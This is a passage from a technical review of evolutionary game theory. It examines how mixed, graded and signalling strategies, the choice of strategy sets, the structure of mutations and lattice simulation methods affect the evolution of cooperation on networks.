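In the well-mixed population, having half the players always cooperate has the same effect as having all players cooperate half the time. On the network the two cases differ, because copying places players next to others with the same strategy. When 90 percent of players are pure cooperators, they meet other cooperators 93 percent of the time, while defectors meet cooperators only 60 percent of the time. If all players cooperate with the same probability, they all meet cooperation equally often.

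The mixed strategy also wins when it competes with the pure ones. Under the replicator equation on graphs, players who cooperate with probability 0.7 have a corrected payoff of about 1.10 when they are rare in a mixture of 90 percent cooperators and 10 percent defectors, while the residents have 0.99. They displace both pure types from any starting mixture. Adding this third strategy therefore lowers cooperation from 90 to 70 percent, which is still higher than in a well-mixed population.

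Under stronger selection, the timing of updates can reverse the network's effect on cooperation. EvoLudo describes lattice simulations of mixed strategies, with payoffs averaged over many encounters. In a snowdrift game where well-mixed populations cooperate 30 percent of the time, players on the lattice cooperated about 10 percent of the time when they all updated at once, but more than 30 percent of the time when they updated one at a time.

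Luck also affects payoffs more with mixed strategies than with graded investments. A player who cooperates half the time may do well or badly in any one encounter, while a player who invests half gets a predictable return. EvoLudo reports that if success depends on a single encounter, these fluctuations destroy the spatial pattern, and the lattice gives the same result as a well-mixed population.

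Such differences also appear in prisoner's dilemmas on networks. In *A study on how Continuous and Mixed strategies differently enhance network reciprocity*, Kokubo, Tanimoto and Hagishima found "considerable inconsistency in equilibrium" among discrete, continuous and mixed strategies. According to *Spatial reciprocity for discrete, continuous and mixed strategy setups*, the pattern depends on whether the game borders on the snowdrift game or on the stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice.

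### When players choose instead of copying

Szabó and Hódsági (2016), in *The role of mixed strategies in spatial evolutionary games*, put cooperators, defectors and a mixed type M on a square lattice with four neighbours per player. They compared the logit rule with imitation by pairwise comparison. Under the logit rule, a player considers every strategy, including ones that no neighbour uses, and usually picks the one that would earn most against its neighbours' current strategies. The noise level K determines how often it picks a worse one.

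For the logit rule, there is a shortcut that works for potential games. In such a game, one table, the potential, records what a player gains from any change of strategy while its partner stays the same. Start with two defectors and set the potential to 0. In the snowdrift game above, a player who switches to cooperation gains S − P = 0.5, so the potential of a cooperator and a defector is 0.5. If the other player now switches too, it loses T − R = 0.5, which brings the potential back to 0. Adding a type M that cooperates half the time gives this table:

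| Potential | defector | cooperator | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| defector | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| cooperator | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| M | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The potential U of the whole lattice is the sum of the entries for all pairs of neighbours. In the long run, the logit rule produces each arrangement with a probability proportional to e<sup>U/K</sup>. As the noise K approaches zero, only the arrangements with the highest potential remain. The largest entry here belongs to a cooperator next to a defector, so the two types alternate like the squares of a chessboard, and M disappears.

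M fails in the same way for every probability of cooperating and all payoffs that Szabó and Hódsági considered. Its entries always lie between those of the pure strategies, so they can never be the largest. The zero-noise phase diagram, which maps the surviving strategies for each S and T, is therefore identical with and without M.

Under imitation, M did far better. With K = 0.3, an M that cooperated half the time took over part of the hawk-dove region (T > 1, S > 0), which includes the snowdrift game. It did so around the line S = T − 1, where cooperating half the time is evolutionarily stable in a well-mixed population. In the stag hunt, M soon died out. For other payoffs, either one pure strategy took over the lattice, or two or three of the strategies coexisted.

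In a game that rewards opposites, copying a neighbour's pure strategy hurts both players because it makes them alike. Copying M avoids this loss. But imitation cannot produce the chessboard pattern of alternating cooperators and defectors, which would be better for the players. In the snowdrift game above, a cooperator and a defector earn 2 in total, while two M players earn 1.5 in total.

The potential also shows how much the rule b/c > k depends on copying. In the donation game, the potential is 0 for two defectors, −c for a mixed pair and −2c for two cooperators. Defectors therefore take over under the logit rule at low noise, however large b is and however few neighbours players have. Network reciprocity disappears because players no longer copy their neighbours.

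### Which games have a potential?

Szabó and Bunth (2018), in *Social dilemmas in multistrategy evolutionary potential games*, extended this method to any number of strategies. It predicts the outcome at low noise from a single table of potential values instead of a long series of simulations. If the largest entry in the table belongs to two players with the same strategy, that strategy takes over the lattice. If it belongs to two different strategies, they form a chessboard pattern.

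The method requires a game without any rock-paper-scissors component. For three strategies, this means that

(a<sub>12</sub> − a<sub>21</sub>) + (a<sub>23</sub> − a<sub>32</sub>) + (a<sub>31</sub> − a<sub>13</sub>) = 0.

Every two-strategy game of this kind has a potential, and it still has one when a mixed strategy is added. Many of the games that make third strategies interesting have none. In the pairwise donation game with loners, the sum is −(b + c), so the game has no potential. With tit-for-tat instead of loners, the sum is −(b + c)(1 − 1/m), which is zero only if the game has a single round (m = 1).

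Szabó and Bunth found that social dilemmas become more common in potential games as strategies are added. They split the payoffs into a part that both players share equally and a part that one gains at the other's expense. The second part doesn't change the players' combined payoff, but it can shift the largest entry of the potential to a pair of strategies that leaves both players worse off than another pair would. In one three-strategy example, this happened in about two thirds of the parameter range they mapped. With more strategies, private gain can diverge from the common interest in more ways. The finding that dilemmas become more common concerns payoffs drawn at random, so it is weak evidence of how often real situations become dilemmas when people get more options.

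### A type between cooperation and defection

A partial cooperator need not be an exact mixture of the other two strategies. *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2023) studied a quasi-cooperator (QC) who slightly exploits cooperators and is less vulnerable to defectors than cooperators are. One set of payoffs was as follows.

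| Payoff to | against a cooperator | against QC | against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cooperator | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| QC | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| a defector | b | b − λ | 0 |

The temptation to defect is b, and λ is the amount by which QC reduces a defector's gain. Cooperators and defectors always play a prisoner's dilemma. But QC earns 0.1 against a defector, while a defector earns 0 against another defector, so QC and defectors play a snowdrift game if b − λ is above 0.5. In a well-mixed population with b = 1.2 and λ = 0.3, the two can coexist, with QC making up 20 percent of the population.

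On a square lattice with imitation, QC did not survive at low λ, and defectors prevailed. Lee and colleagues tried 14,641 combinations of payoffs and found that defectors took over for a much larger share of them on the lattice than in a well-mixed population. The difference was greatest at low λ, where QC and defectors play the snowdrift game. The lattice helped QC only where QC did well against defectors and defectors gained little from QC.

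The result changed when players used short-sighted best response. Under this rule, a player considers one of the other two strategies, works out what it would earn if all its neighbours kept theirs, and is more likely to switch if it would earn more. Cooperators and QC then survived on the lattice at every temptation value from 1 to 2.

Lee and colleagues conclude that this rule restores the benefit of fixed partners, but noise probably explains part of the effect. They set the noise parameter K to 0.5, which is large compared with many of the payoff differences. A defector surrounded by four defectors would lose 0.4 by becoming an unconditional cooperator, yet each time it tries this change, it has a 1/(1 + e<sup>0.8</sup>), or 31 percent, chance of accepting it. Strategies that cannot die out under such a rule may survive even if the network gives them no advantage.

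### Investments that grow from almost nothing

With only two strategies, the first cooperator must appear fully formed. Graded investments make it possible to ask whether cooperation can grow in small steps. In the continuous prisoner's dilemma, a player who invests I pays C(I) and gives the partner B(I). The test for small changes then favours a higher investment as long as B′(I) > kC′(I), where the primes denote the extra benefit and cost of a little more investment. If returns diminish, the population stops at the level that maximises

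B(I) − kC(I).

The rule b/c > k is the special case with two levels of cooperation. When cooperation varies continuously, the number of neighbours (k) determines how much cooperation evolves as well as whether it wins.

Killingback, Doebeli and Knowlton simulated such a game in 1999, with B(I) = 8(1 − e<sup>−I</sup>) and C(I) = 0.7I. *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli, describes how players on a 70 × 70 lattice interacted with their eight nearest neighbours and copied the most successful one, with occasional small mutations. Investments started at no more than 0.0001 and rose to an average of about 1.05. Players would earn the most if they all invested 2.44, but at 1.05 they already earn about 80 percent of that maximum. In a well-mixed population, investments fall to zero.

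Ifti and colleagues then enlarged the neighbourhoods:

| Neighbours | Average investment |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | about the same |
| 48 | 0.85 |
| 80 | 0.6 |
| 120 | 0.04 |

The weak-selection formula predicts an investment of only 0.36 with eight neighbours and none with twelve or more. Always copying the best neighbour on a lattice therefore sustains cooperation in much larger neighbourhoods than the formula predicts. Overlap between neighbourhoods probably contributes, since Ifti and colleagues found that clustered social networks could have about ten times as many links per player as random networks before investment collapsed.

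Cooperation also required players to learn from roughly the same neighbours they interacted with. Investment collapsed if either the learning neighbourhood or the interaction neighbourhood extended just one ring further than the other.

Graded contributions give similar results in group games. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies networks on which every player belongs to groups of n members, under death-birth updating. If benefits are proportional to total investment, contributions go to the maximum when b/c > n²/(n + 2) and to zero otherwise, where b is the multiplication factor when c = 1. This threshold, about 3.57 in groups of five, is the same as for all-or-nothing contributions.

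If benefits level off, contributions settle at an intermediate value. In Luo and colleagues' example with groups of five, this value is 0.53 of the maximum investment. By the same reasoning, it would be 0.46 in a well-mixed population, and the best level for the group would be 0.78. If benefits appear only once total investment nears a threshold, contributions that start too low can fall back to zero, even though a higher level would be stable.

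Gradual changes in investment can also produce distinct cooperators and defectors. EvoLudo's *The origin of cooperators and defectors* describes a well-mixed snowdrift game in which investments split into a high and a low group that coexist. Luo and colleagues report that later work by Hauert and others found less of this splitting in structured populations. A network may therefore affect whether distinct cooperators and defectors arise.

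Structure between groups can also maintain investment. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026) placed well-mixed groups along a line, where each group played against its nearest neighbours. Cooperation always declined within groups, but it persisted overall because groups could split or die out. Investment was higher when this selection between groups acted locally.

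### More levels in a repeated game

A wider choice of investments can also affect reciprocity, even without a network. Stewart, Parsons and Plotkin (2016), in *Evolutionary consequences of behavioral diversity*, studied pairs of players using memory-one strategies in an endlessly repeated public goods game. Each player received r/2 times the pair's total investment, minus the player's own investment, with r between 1 and 2. The simulations used populations of 100 players. In some populations, players could invest only 0 or 1, while in others they could choose from 11 levels from 0 to 1.

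At low r, populations with 11 levels invested and earned more than populations with two levels, but at high r they earned about 10 percent less.

The explanation involves strategies that use just two levels, a high one, C<sub>2</sub>, for cooperating and a low one, C<sub>1</sub>, for punishing a partner who invests too little. In a population of N players, some strategy of this kind can keep investment at C<sub>2</sub> and resist every invader that would earn more, whatever levels the invader can use, if and only if

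C<sub>1</sub>/C<sub>2</sub> < (r − 1)/(r/2 + 1/(N − 2)).

With 100 players, the low investment level must be below 33 percent of the high level to deter defectors at r = 1.2. At r = 1.8, anything below 88 percent is enough, so a small cut in investment deters defectors when returns are high.

This makes cooperation easier to protect, including cooperation at a moderate level. With 11 levels there are 55 possible pairs. At r = 1.5, 40 of them meet the condition, and the higher level is below the maximum in 33 of those. A population can therefore get stuck at moderate investment. When r is low, few pairs meet the condition, and the extra levels help by providing more ways to sustain any cooperation at all.

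### A different action for each neighbour

Neighbour-specific actions, unlike the other two kinds of partial cooperation, let a player choose whom to help. Sendiña-Nadal, Leyva and colleagues (2020), in *Diverse strategic identities induce dynamical states in evolutionary games*, simulated the donation game on random and scale-free networks of 1,000 players with four neighbours on average. Each player checked whether its highest-earning neighbour had cooperated with it, then considered copying that action on each of its own links.

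Defection dominated when b/c was well below the average number of neighbours. At high b/c and low noise, nearly all links became cooperative. In between, for example at b/c = 5, cooperation and defection coexisted, and the whole network shifted between periods when one or the other was more common. These shifts continued for a million rounds and were larger on scale-free networks and when players had more neighbours.

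The donation game has only two actions and no cyclic dominance, yet here it produced lasting swings. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues attribute them to players' freedom to treat neighbours differently. Their update rule may also contribute, because a player who copies how a neighbour treated it is partly reciprocating. The b/c > k rule they use for comparison instead assumes that players copy a neighbour's strategy.

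The swings persisted through several changes to the model, including errors in up to 10 percent of copied actions. But the state of full cooperation disappeared when half of the players instead chose whichever action had earned them more on average in the previous round, although cooperators and defectors could still coexist.

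## Do the results depend on which strategies the modeller leaves out?

Loners can rescue cooperation and antisocial punishers can undermine it, so a model's outcome can depend on which strategies it includes. In a model of signalling on a lattice, going from four strategies to eight cut the benefit needed for high cooperation from nearly eight times the cost to just over four times. Even when a model includes every strategy, the outcome also depends on how often each new strategy appears.

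### Why hand-picked lists are risky

Modellers usually pick their strategies by hand. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen argue that this is riskier in today's models than it was in older ones. Under the replicator equation, a strategy that always earns less than another dies out, so a modeller can safely ignore it. In a finite population with noise, such a strategy can change how common the other strategies are, or let the population drift from one stable state to another. A strategy that hardly anyone uses may therefore affect how much cooperation there is.

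A simple example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat. Two of the three strategies cooperate, and five others that also react only to the partner's last move are left out. In simulations with populations as small as 20, including only these three strategies led to a modest overestimate of cooperation. Under weaker selection, players who cooperate once and then always defect can be about as common as unconditional defectors, though few modellers would think to include them.

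García and Traulsen propose three principles for choosing a list:

- include every strategy that needs the same information and computation as those already on it
- spell out the interaction, including who can observe and affect whom
- connect the assumptions to established empirical findings.

The second principle can also shorten the list of strategies. For example, loners who cannot see who contributed have no basis for punishing anyone. If nobody can punish loners either, only nine of the 24 strategies in Rand and Nowak's model of punishment remain.

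The third principle matters when players help according to reputation. Standard models give everyone the same fixed norm for judging others, although experiments show that people's norms vary. Cooperation is high when everyone uses one strict norm and players choose only among four ways of acting on reputations. It collapses when players can also adopt any of 16 norms, which makes 64 strategies. Players who behave alike but judge by different norms earn the same, so the norms drift at random.

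### A direct test with signals

*Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model can miss when it includes only some of the possible strategies. It extended a model from *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025). Before a donation game, each player either signals an intention to cooperate or stays silent. The signal is cheap talk, meaning it is free and not binding. Both players see each other's choice and then cooperate or defect. A strategy specifies whether to signal, whether to cooperate with a signaller and whether to cooperate with a silent player, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible strategies.

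| Strategy | Signals? | Towards a signaller | Towards a silent player | In the earlier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unconditional cooperator | yes | cooperates | cooperates | yes |
| conditional cooperator | yes | cooperates | defects | yes |
| false signaller | yes | defects | defects | yes |
| silent defector | no | defects | defects | yes |
| suspicious cooperator | no | defects | cooperates | no |
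| silent cooperator | no | cooperates | cooperates | no |
| signaller who helps only silent players | yes | defects | cooperates | no |
| silent player who helps only signallers | no | cooperates | defects | no |

Despite their different names, conditional and suspicious cooperators are symmetric. Swapping signalling and silence throughout the table turns one into the other. Each cooperates only with players who sent the same message as it did, so silence can identify partners just as well as a signal can. The earlier model included only one of these two types.

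Song and colleagues scaled the payoffs so that R = 1, S = −d, T = 1 + d and P = 0, where d = c/(b − c) is the strength of the dilemma. The benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is therefore 1 + 1/d. Every strategy except the unconditional cooperator and the silent defector also loses γ from its payoff in each game, a reasoning cost that represents the effort of deliberate thinking.

Each player on a 200 × 200 lattice played with its four nearest neighbours. All strategies started with equal probability. Players updated by pairwise comparison with a random neighbour. The selection strength was 10, so a player copied a neighbour who had earned 0.5 more about 99 percent of the time. One update in 100,000 was a mutation, which produced about 12,000 mutants over a run of 30,000 rounds of updating. Song and colleagues averaged the last 5,000 rounds.

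### Four strategies against eight

With four strategies, cooperation fell quickly once d exceeded about 0.15 (b/c = 7.7). With all eight, it stayed high up to about d = 0.3 (b/c = 4.3). A larger proportion of cooperators doesn't explain the difference, because exactly half of the strategies in each list cooperate with their own kind.

The earlier model relied on a cycle of three strategies. Conditional cooperators displaced silent defectors, unconditional cooperators displaced conditional ones, and silent defectors displaced unconditional cooperators. With all eight strategies, d = 0.02 and γ = 0.06, suspicious cooperators joined the cycle. The payoffs show how each step works:

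- **Conditional cooperators displace silent defectors.** Two neighbouring conditional cooperators surrounded by silent defectors earn 1 − 4γ = 0.76 each, while the defectors around them earn nothing.
- **Unconditional cooperators displace conditional ones.** Both types cooperate with each other, but the unconditional ones save the reasoning cost.
- **Suspicious cooperators displace unconditional ones.** A single suspicious cooperator among unconditional ones earns 4 × (1.02 − 0.06) = 3.84. Each of its neighbours earns 3 − 0.02 = 2.98.
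- **Silent defectors displace suspicious cooperators,** who mistake them for their own kind.

In the third step, the newcomer earns less than the 4 it would have as an unconditional cooperator. It spreads because it harms the neighbours who then compare themselves with it. In a well-mixed population, a lone suspicious cooperator would lack this local advantage and would fail whenever γ exceeded d.

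The first step also suggests why high cooperation ended at a reasoning cost of about 0.25 with either list. Above that value, 1 − 4γ is negative, so a pair of conditional cooperators can no longer spread among silent defectors.

In the weak dilemma (d = 0.02), fewer strategies survived as the reasoning cost γ rose. At γ = 0.02, every strategy survived except the silent cooperator, including the two in the table's last two rows, which defect against their own kind but cooperate with each other. At γ = 0.15, only unconditional cooperators and silent defectors remained, and cooperation depended on clusters alone.

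Song and colleagues predicted in the earlier paper that more strategies would complicate the dynamics "without altering the main result". The three-strategy cycle did survive in part of the range, but they did not predict that cooperation could arise by a different route or that cooperators could withstand a dilemma twice as strong.

### When false signallers prevail

In a stronger dilemma (d = 0.2, or b/c = 6), cooperation fell and then recovered as the reasoning cost γ rose. It was fairly high at γ = 0.02, where seven strategies coexisted. It then dropped sharply in a band between roughly 0.08 and 0.2, where false signallers thrived and were the most common type at γ = 0.1. By γ = 0.18, near the upper end of the band, cooperation had recovered through the three-strategy cycle.

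Suspicious cooperators probably explain why the band doesn't extend down to zero. They defect against anyone who signals, so a false signaller gains nothing from them. But they pay γ in every game, and silent defectors, who pay nothing, exploit them. As γ rises, suspicious cooperators become too rare to hold back false signallers. At still higher γ, false signallers lose to silent defectors, who earn the same in a population of defectors but don't pay for deliberation.

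In the four-strategy model at the same d, false signallers took over the lattice when reasoning had no cost. When it had a cost of up to about 0.14, they coexisted with conditional cooperators and silent defectors. The four-strategy model therefore overstated how well false signalling does when the cost of reasoning is low.

Cooperation still failed in a well-mixed population when more strategies were added. With d = 0.2 and no reasoning cost, false signallers and silent defectors took over as selection became stronger. With a reasoning cost of γ = 0.2, silent defectors prevailed. A few cooperators survived, but only under weak selection. A rare conditional cooperator in a well-mixed population incurs γ in every game and almost never meets another conditional cooperator. On a lattice, copying places conditional cooperators next to each other.

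Under weak selection on the lattice, the effect of leaving out strategies can be calculated without simulation. With σ = 5/3 and rare mutation, the theorem on structure coefficients gives the highest reasoning cost at which conditional cooperators are more common than unconditional ones. This limit is (3 + 6d)/16 with eight strategies and half that with four, which agrees with the boundaries that Song and colleagues give. At d = 0.2, the limits are 0.26 and 0.13. The limit is lower with four strategies because two of the four omitted strategies exploit unconditional cooperators, while conditional cooperators lose to one of the omitted strategies and exploit two others.

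### What "complete" can mean

In their August 2026 revision, Song and colleagues define "complete" narrowly. Their list contains every deterministic strategy for a single game with two possible messages and no errors. It leaves out strategies that involve random choice, memory of earlier games or more than two messages.

More messages could change the result considerably. With K possible messages there are K × 2<sup>K</sup> deterministic strategies, which is 24 for three messages and 64 for four. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* studies a simpler list, in which each player carries one of K visible tags and either always defects or cooperates only with players who have the same tag. When mutation is rare, cooperators outnumber defectors in a well-mixed population if

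b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1).

The theorem's pairwise margins give the same condition. With σ = 1, a cooperator loses to the defector with its own tag by 2c, beats each of the K − 1 other defectors by b − c, and ties with every other cooperator. Its total is positive when (K − 1)(b − c) > 2c, which is the inequality above rearranged. For a network, the margins give b/c > (Kσ + 1)/(Kσ − 1).

| Number of tags | Well-mixed population | Network with four neighbours |
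|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

With one tag, the network threshold is the usual b/c > k. Each further tag lowers it, because cooperators can recognise each other by another tag that most defectors do not share. These thresholds assume weak selection and that reasoning does not reduce payoffs, so they don't contradict Song and colleagues' well-mixed simulations, in which defectors win.

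In a repeated game, the list of possible strategies has no natural end, because a strategy could depend on everything that has happened so far. *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines completeness by what strategies outside a set can achieve. A set is best-reply-complete if, against each of its members, some member does as well as any possible strategy. It is payoff-complete if, whenever an outside strategy plays against a member, some member could replace the outside strategy without changing either player's payoff.

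They show that an unbiased set, which includes all strategies of the same kind, can still fail both tests. In one example, b = 3, c = 1 and a player looks only at the partner's last two moves. The player always cooperates if both moves were cooperative, cooperates 85 percent of the time if one was, and never cooperates if neither was. Two such players earn 2 per round each, and no other strategy that looks only at the partner's last two moves earns more against them. But a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting earns 0.85 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.05. The alternator is not in the set because it reacts to its own last move. A simulation restricted to the set could therefore produce a stable winner that a very simple strategy outside the set would beat.

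LaPorte and colleagues prove that a set of limited-memory strategies is complete in both senses if it meets two conditions. Players must use the same information about their own moves as about their partner's, and they must be able to update that information from the latest round alone. The full set of memory-one strategies meets both conditions. The set of strategies that react only to the partner's last move does not, although it is still payoff-complete in the donation game, but not in the snowdrift game.

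This guarantee covers less on a network. With four neighbours and death-birth updating, residents resist rare invaders if 15R + S > 11T + 5P. Payoff-completeness ensures that a member of the set can match an outsider's S and T, the payoffs when residents and invaders meet, but it doesn't guarantee a match for P, which invaders earn from each other. An outsider that cooperates well with its own kind might therefore invade a network even if no member of a payoff-complete set can.

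### The case for short lists

A short list of strategies lets modellers see why a result occurs. Song and colleagues chose a minimal design, with four signalling strategies, so that they could follow a single cycle across the lattice. Longer lists quickly become hard to study. If players remember the last two rounds, there are already 65,536 deterministic strategies.

A long list may also contain strategies that nobody uses. According to *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016), people find it hard to remember past interactions accurately, so it makes sense to ask how simple a strategy can be. Having more strategies to choose from doesn't always help a player, either. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) let players with different ranges of strategies learn against each other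 in a repeated donation game. Players with the smaller range sometimes did better.

García and Traulsen accept small models but want them checked against larger ones. Simulating the full list of strategies can identify the few that matter, which the modeller can then analyse in detail. Sometimes the check confirms the smaller model's result. For example, when loners take no part in punishment, the full list of nine strategies gives the same level of cooperation under strong selection as a hand-picked four.

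They answer the worry about implausible behaviour by arguing that a rare strategy can still matter, since it may give the population a way into or out of defection. A model can also explain why antisocial punishment is absent only if it allows that behaviour in the first place. The signalling test supports them on this point, because leaving out suspicious cooperators changed the result. Suspicious cooperators look odd, but they are no more complicated than conditional cooperators.

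The reply is weaker for strategies that only add complexity. Models that include every possible strategy usually make each one equally likely to appear as a mutant, however strange it is. That is also an assumption about behaviour, and it can affect the results as much as the choice of which strategies to include.

### How new strategies arise

With two strategies and rare mutation, A is more common than B if

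u<sub>B→A</sub>ρ<sub>A</sub> > u<sub>A→B</sub>ρ<sub>B</sub>,

where u<sub>B→A</sub> is the chance that a B-player's strategy mutates to A, and ρ<sub>A</sub> is the fixation probability of a single A-player. Frequent enough mutation towards A can therefore outweigh any disadvantage in the game, as long as selection is not infinitely strong. In a well-mixed donation game with 50 players, c = 1 and a selection strength of 0.1, a defector is about e<sup>5</sup>, or 150, times as likely to take over as a cooperator. Cooperators would still be more common if mutations towards cooperation were more than 150 times as frequent as those towards defection.

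*The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) tested less extreme differences. It used the eight deterministic strategies that react to the partner's last move, each defined by three choices: the first move, the response to cooperation and the response to defection. In one version a mutant could have any of the eight strategies, while in the other a mutation changed only one of the three choices.

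One-step mutation reduced cooperation substantially, and unconditional defectors overtook tit-for-tat at a much lower selection strength. Tit-for-tat differs from unconditional defection in two choices, the first move and the response to cooperation, so it can now arise in a population of defectors only through an intermediate strategy. The result also depends on which strategies count as one step apart. When García and Traulsen swapped the positions of two strategies, a player who defects once and then always cooperates became the most common type under strong selection.

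García and Traulsen found a similar effect with the 24 strategies in their punishment model. When they allowed only one-step mutations, each strategy had 5 possible mutants instead of 23, and loners who punish nobody became one of the three most common types. They see no reason why a network would remove such effects, but they did not test this.

The results for tags depend on the same kind of assumption. The threshold (K + 1)/(K − 1) holds only if a single mutation can change both a player's tag and its behaviour. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* finds that if separate genes control the two, the threshold no longer falls with the number of tags and becomes very large when mutation is rare. Defectors who share a tag are vulnerable to cooperators with a different tag, but with separate genes such cooperators can appear only if both genes mutate at once.

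A modeller can avoid a fixed list by drawing strategies at random from a large space. Szabó and Fáth describe how Nowak and Sigmund did this in 1992 with 100 strategies, each defined by its probabilities of cooperating after the partner cooperates or defects. All 100 were present from the start, so no other strategy could be selected. Later models keep drawing new strategies as mutants, so how they are drawn matters.

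In Nowak's well-mixed simulations of 2026, each memory-one mutant had four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each probability had a one-third chance of being almost 0, a one-third chance of being almost 1, and otherwise fell anywhere in between. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1 percent, populations reached the highest possible payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tried. When he drew the probabilities uniformly instead, they reached it in few games. Useful strategies such as win-stay, lose-shift have probabilities close to 0 or 1. A uniform draw puts all four probabilities within 0.1 of that strategy's values once in 10,000 draws, while Nowak's method does so about once in 55.

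Using only the extreme values also worked poorly for memory-one strategies. The 16 nearly deterministic ones reached the highest payoff in few games and in no prisoner's dilemma, whereas the 65,536 that remember two rounds did so in every game. A modeller can therefore include every deterministic strategy of a given kind and still leave out the forgiving ones that sustain cooperation.

In *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025), much of a new strategy's apparent success comes from how often mutants use it. The strategy competed with eight others. Cooperation rose a great deal when half of all mutants used it, but much less when mutants used all nine strategies equally often.

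*Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* also provides some evidence on this, from memory-one strategies in a spatially structured population. At a mutation rate of 0.5 percent, runs that started from each of the 16 deterministic strategies all moved towards the same final strategy, so the starting strategy made little difference. However, the evolutionary path changed qualitatively at a critical mutation rate near 2.5 percent.

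## When do simulations of many strategies give the wrong answer?

Outside weak selection, models with many strategies on a network are usually too complicated to solve, so researchers simulate them. A simulation can give the wrong answer because a strategy died out that would have survived on a larger lattice, or because the run ended before the population settled. Even without these errors, a result may hold only for one selection strength or update rule.

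### How a simulation is run

Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mutation mitigates finite-size effects in spatial evolutionary games*, describe a typical procedure for the public goods game with loners. The edges of a square lattice wrap around, so every player has four neighbours, and each player starts with a random strategy. The program then repeats one step many times. It picks a random player and a random neighbour, works out both payoffs, and lets the player copy the neighbour with probability

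1/(1 + e<sup>(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K</sup>),

where K is the noise in copying. Shen and colleagues also add a small cost of switching. A round contains as many steps as there are players. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds, and Shen and colleagues averaged the shares over the last 5,000. They repeated every setting 100 times.

Without mutation, an extinct strategy never returns, because players can copy only strategies that somebody still uses. With two strategies, an extinction is easy to notice because everyone then plays the same strategy. With more strategies, the survivors may settle into a steady mixture that looks like a genuine result.

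Szabó and Fáth explain that large lattices matter because different combinations of strategies form in different places in the early rounds, then compete along their borders. Whether a strategy survives depends largely on whether it belongs to a combination that the others can't displace. On a small lattice, a strategy may die out before its combination has formed.

Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game*, give an example with eight strategies: cooperators, defectors, loners and five types of tolerant player, M<sub>0</sub> to M<sub>4</sub>. An M<sub>i</sub> player contributes if fewer than i members of the group defect and abstains otherwise. Either way, it pays γ to find out how many defect. For some values of r and γ, M<sub>2</sub> players and defectors coexist on smaller lattices, but on a large enough lattice only M<sub>1</sub>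 and M<sub>2</sub> players survive, and they all contribute. A small simulation would therefore wrongly suggest that defectors survive.

Simulations can give the wrong answer even when the population is large. Szolnoki and Perc warn that a simulation with a random start may miss the most stable outcome even on a 6000 × 6000 lattice, with 36 million players. In well-mixed populations of 10 million, they sometimes got different outcomes when they changed only the random numbers.

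### Letting mixtures compete across a border

A more reliable method is to prepare the competing outcomes separately. A subsystem solution is a stable outcome for some subset of the strategies when the others are absent. It may be a single strategy, a steady mixture or a cycle. Szolnoki and Perc compare two such solutions as follows:

1. Divide the lattice into two halves, and fill each at random with the strategies of one subset.
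2. Keep the border closed until both halves have settled into their typical shares and spatial patterns.
3. Open the border and see which solution takes over the whole lattice.

They used this method to compare a mixture of defectors, cooperators and loners with a mixture of defectors, cooperators and the tolerant players M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub>. At γ = 0.35, the mixture with loners won when r was 2.80, and the mixture with tolerant players won when r was 2.81. Both mixtures are stable on their own at both values, so the outcome of a simulation from a random start near this boundary could depend on which mixture formed first. Perc later wrote a separate paper about the method, *Stability of subsystem solutions in agent-based models*.

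*Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (2011) used the same kind of test on mild cooperators, defectors, peer punishers and pool punishers. Defectors and pool punishers could form a three-way cycle with either mild cooperators or peer punishers. With r = 2, a fine of 0.7 and a punishment cost of 0.025, the cycle with peer punishers took over the other cycle's territory. Mild cooperators therefore disappeared, even though they could have persisted in their cycle if it had been the only one. The paper concludes that such tests are unavoidable with more than three strategies.

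The number of subsets to check grows quickly with the number of strategies. Four strategies have 15 non-empty subsets, eight have 255, and the 24 strategies in Rand and Nowak's punishment model have more than 16 million. A researcher can rule out many subsets because some of their members die out, but has to show first that they do. Contests between pairs of solutions may also have no overall winner, because a mixture can be part of a cycle, as happens with pool punishment.

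### What rare mutation can repair

Mutation is a remedy that takes less computation, and it works by bringing back strategies that died out by chance. Shen and colleagues tested it in the game with loners. On a 2000 × 2000 lattice, all three strategies coexist at both r = 2.02 and r = 4.6. On a 200 × 200 lattice without mutation, defectors died out at r = 2.02, and loners could die out at r = 4.6. With a mutation rate of one in a million, the small lattice gave the same results as the large one. At this rate, a mutant appears about once every 25 rounds, or 4,000 times in a run.

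The rate has to be high enough to replace lost strategies but low enough not to disturb the spatial pattern. Shen and colleagues found these ranges:

| Lattice | Suitable mutation rates at r = 2.02 | Suitable mutation rates at r = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| 200 × 200 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |

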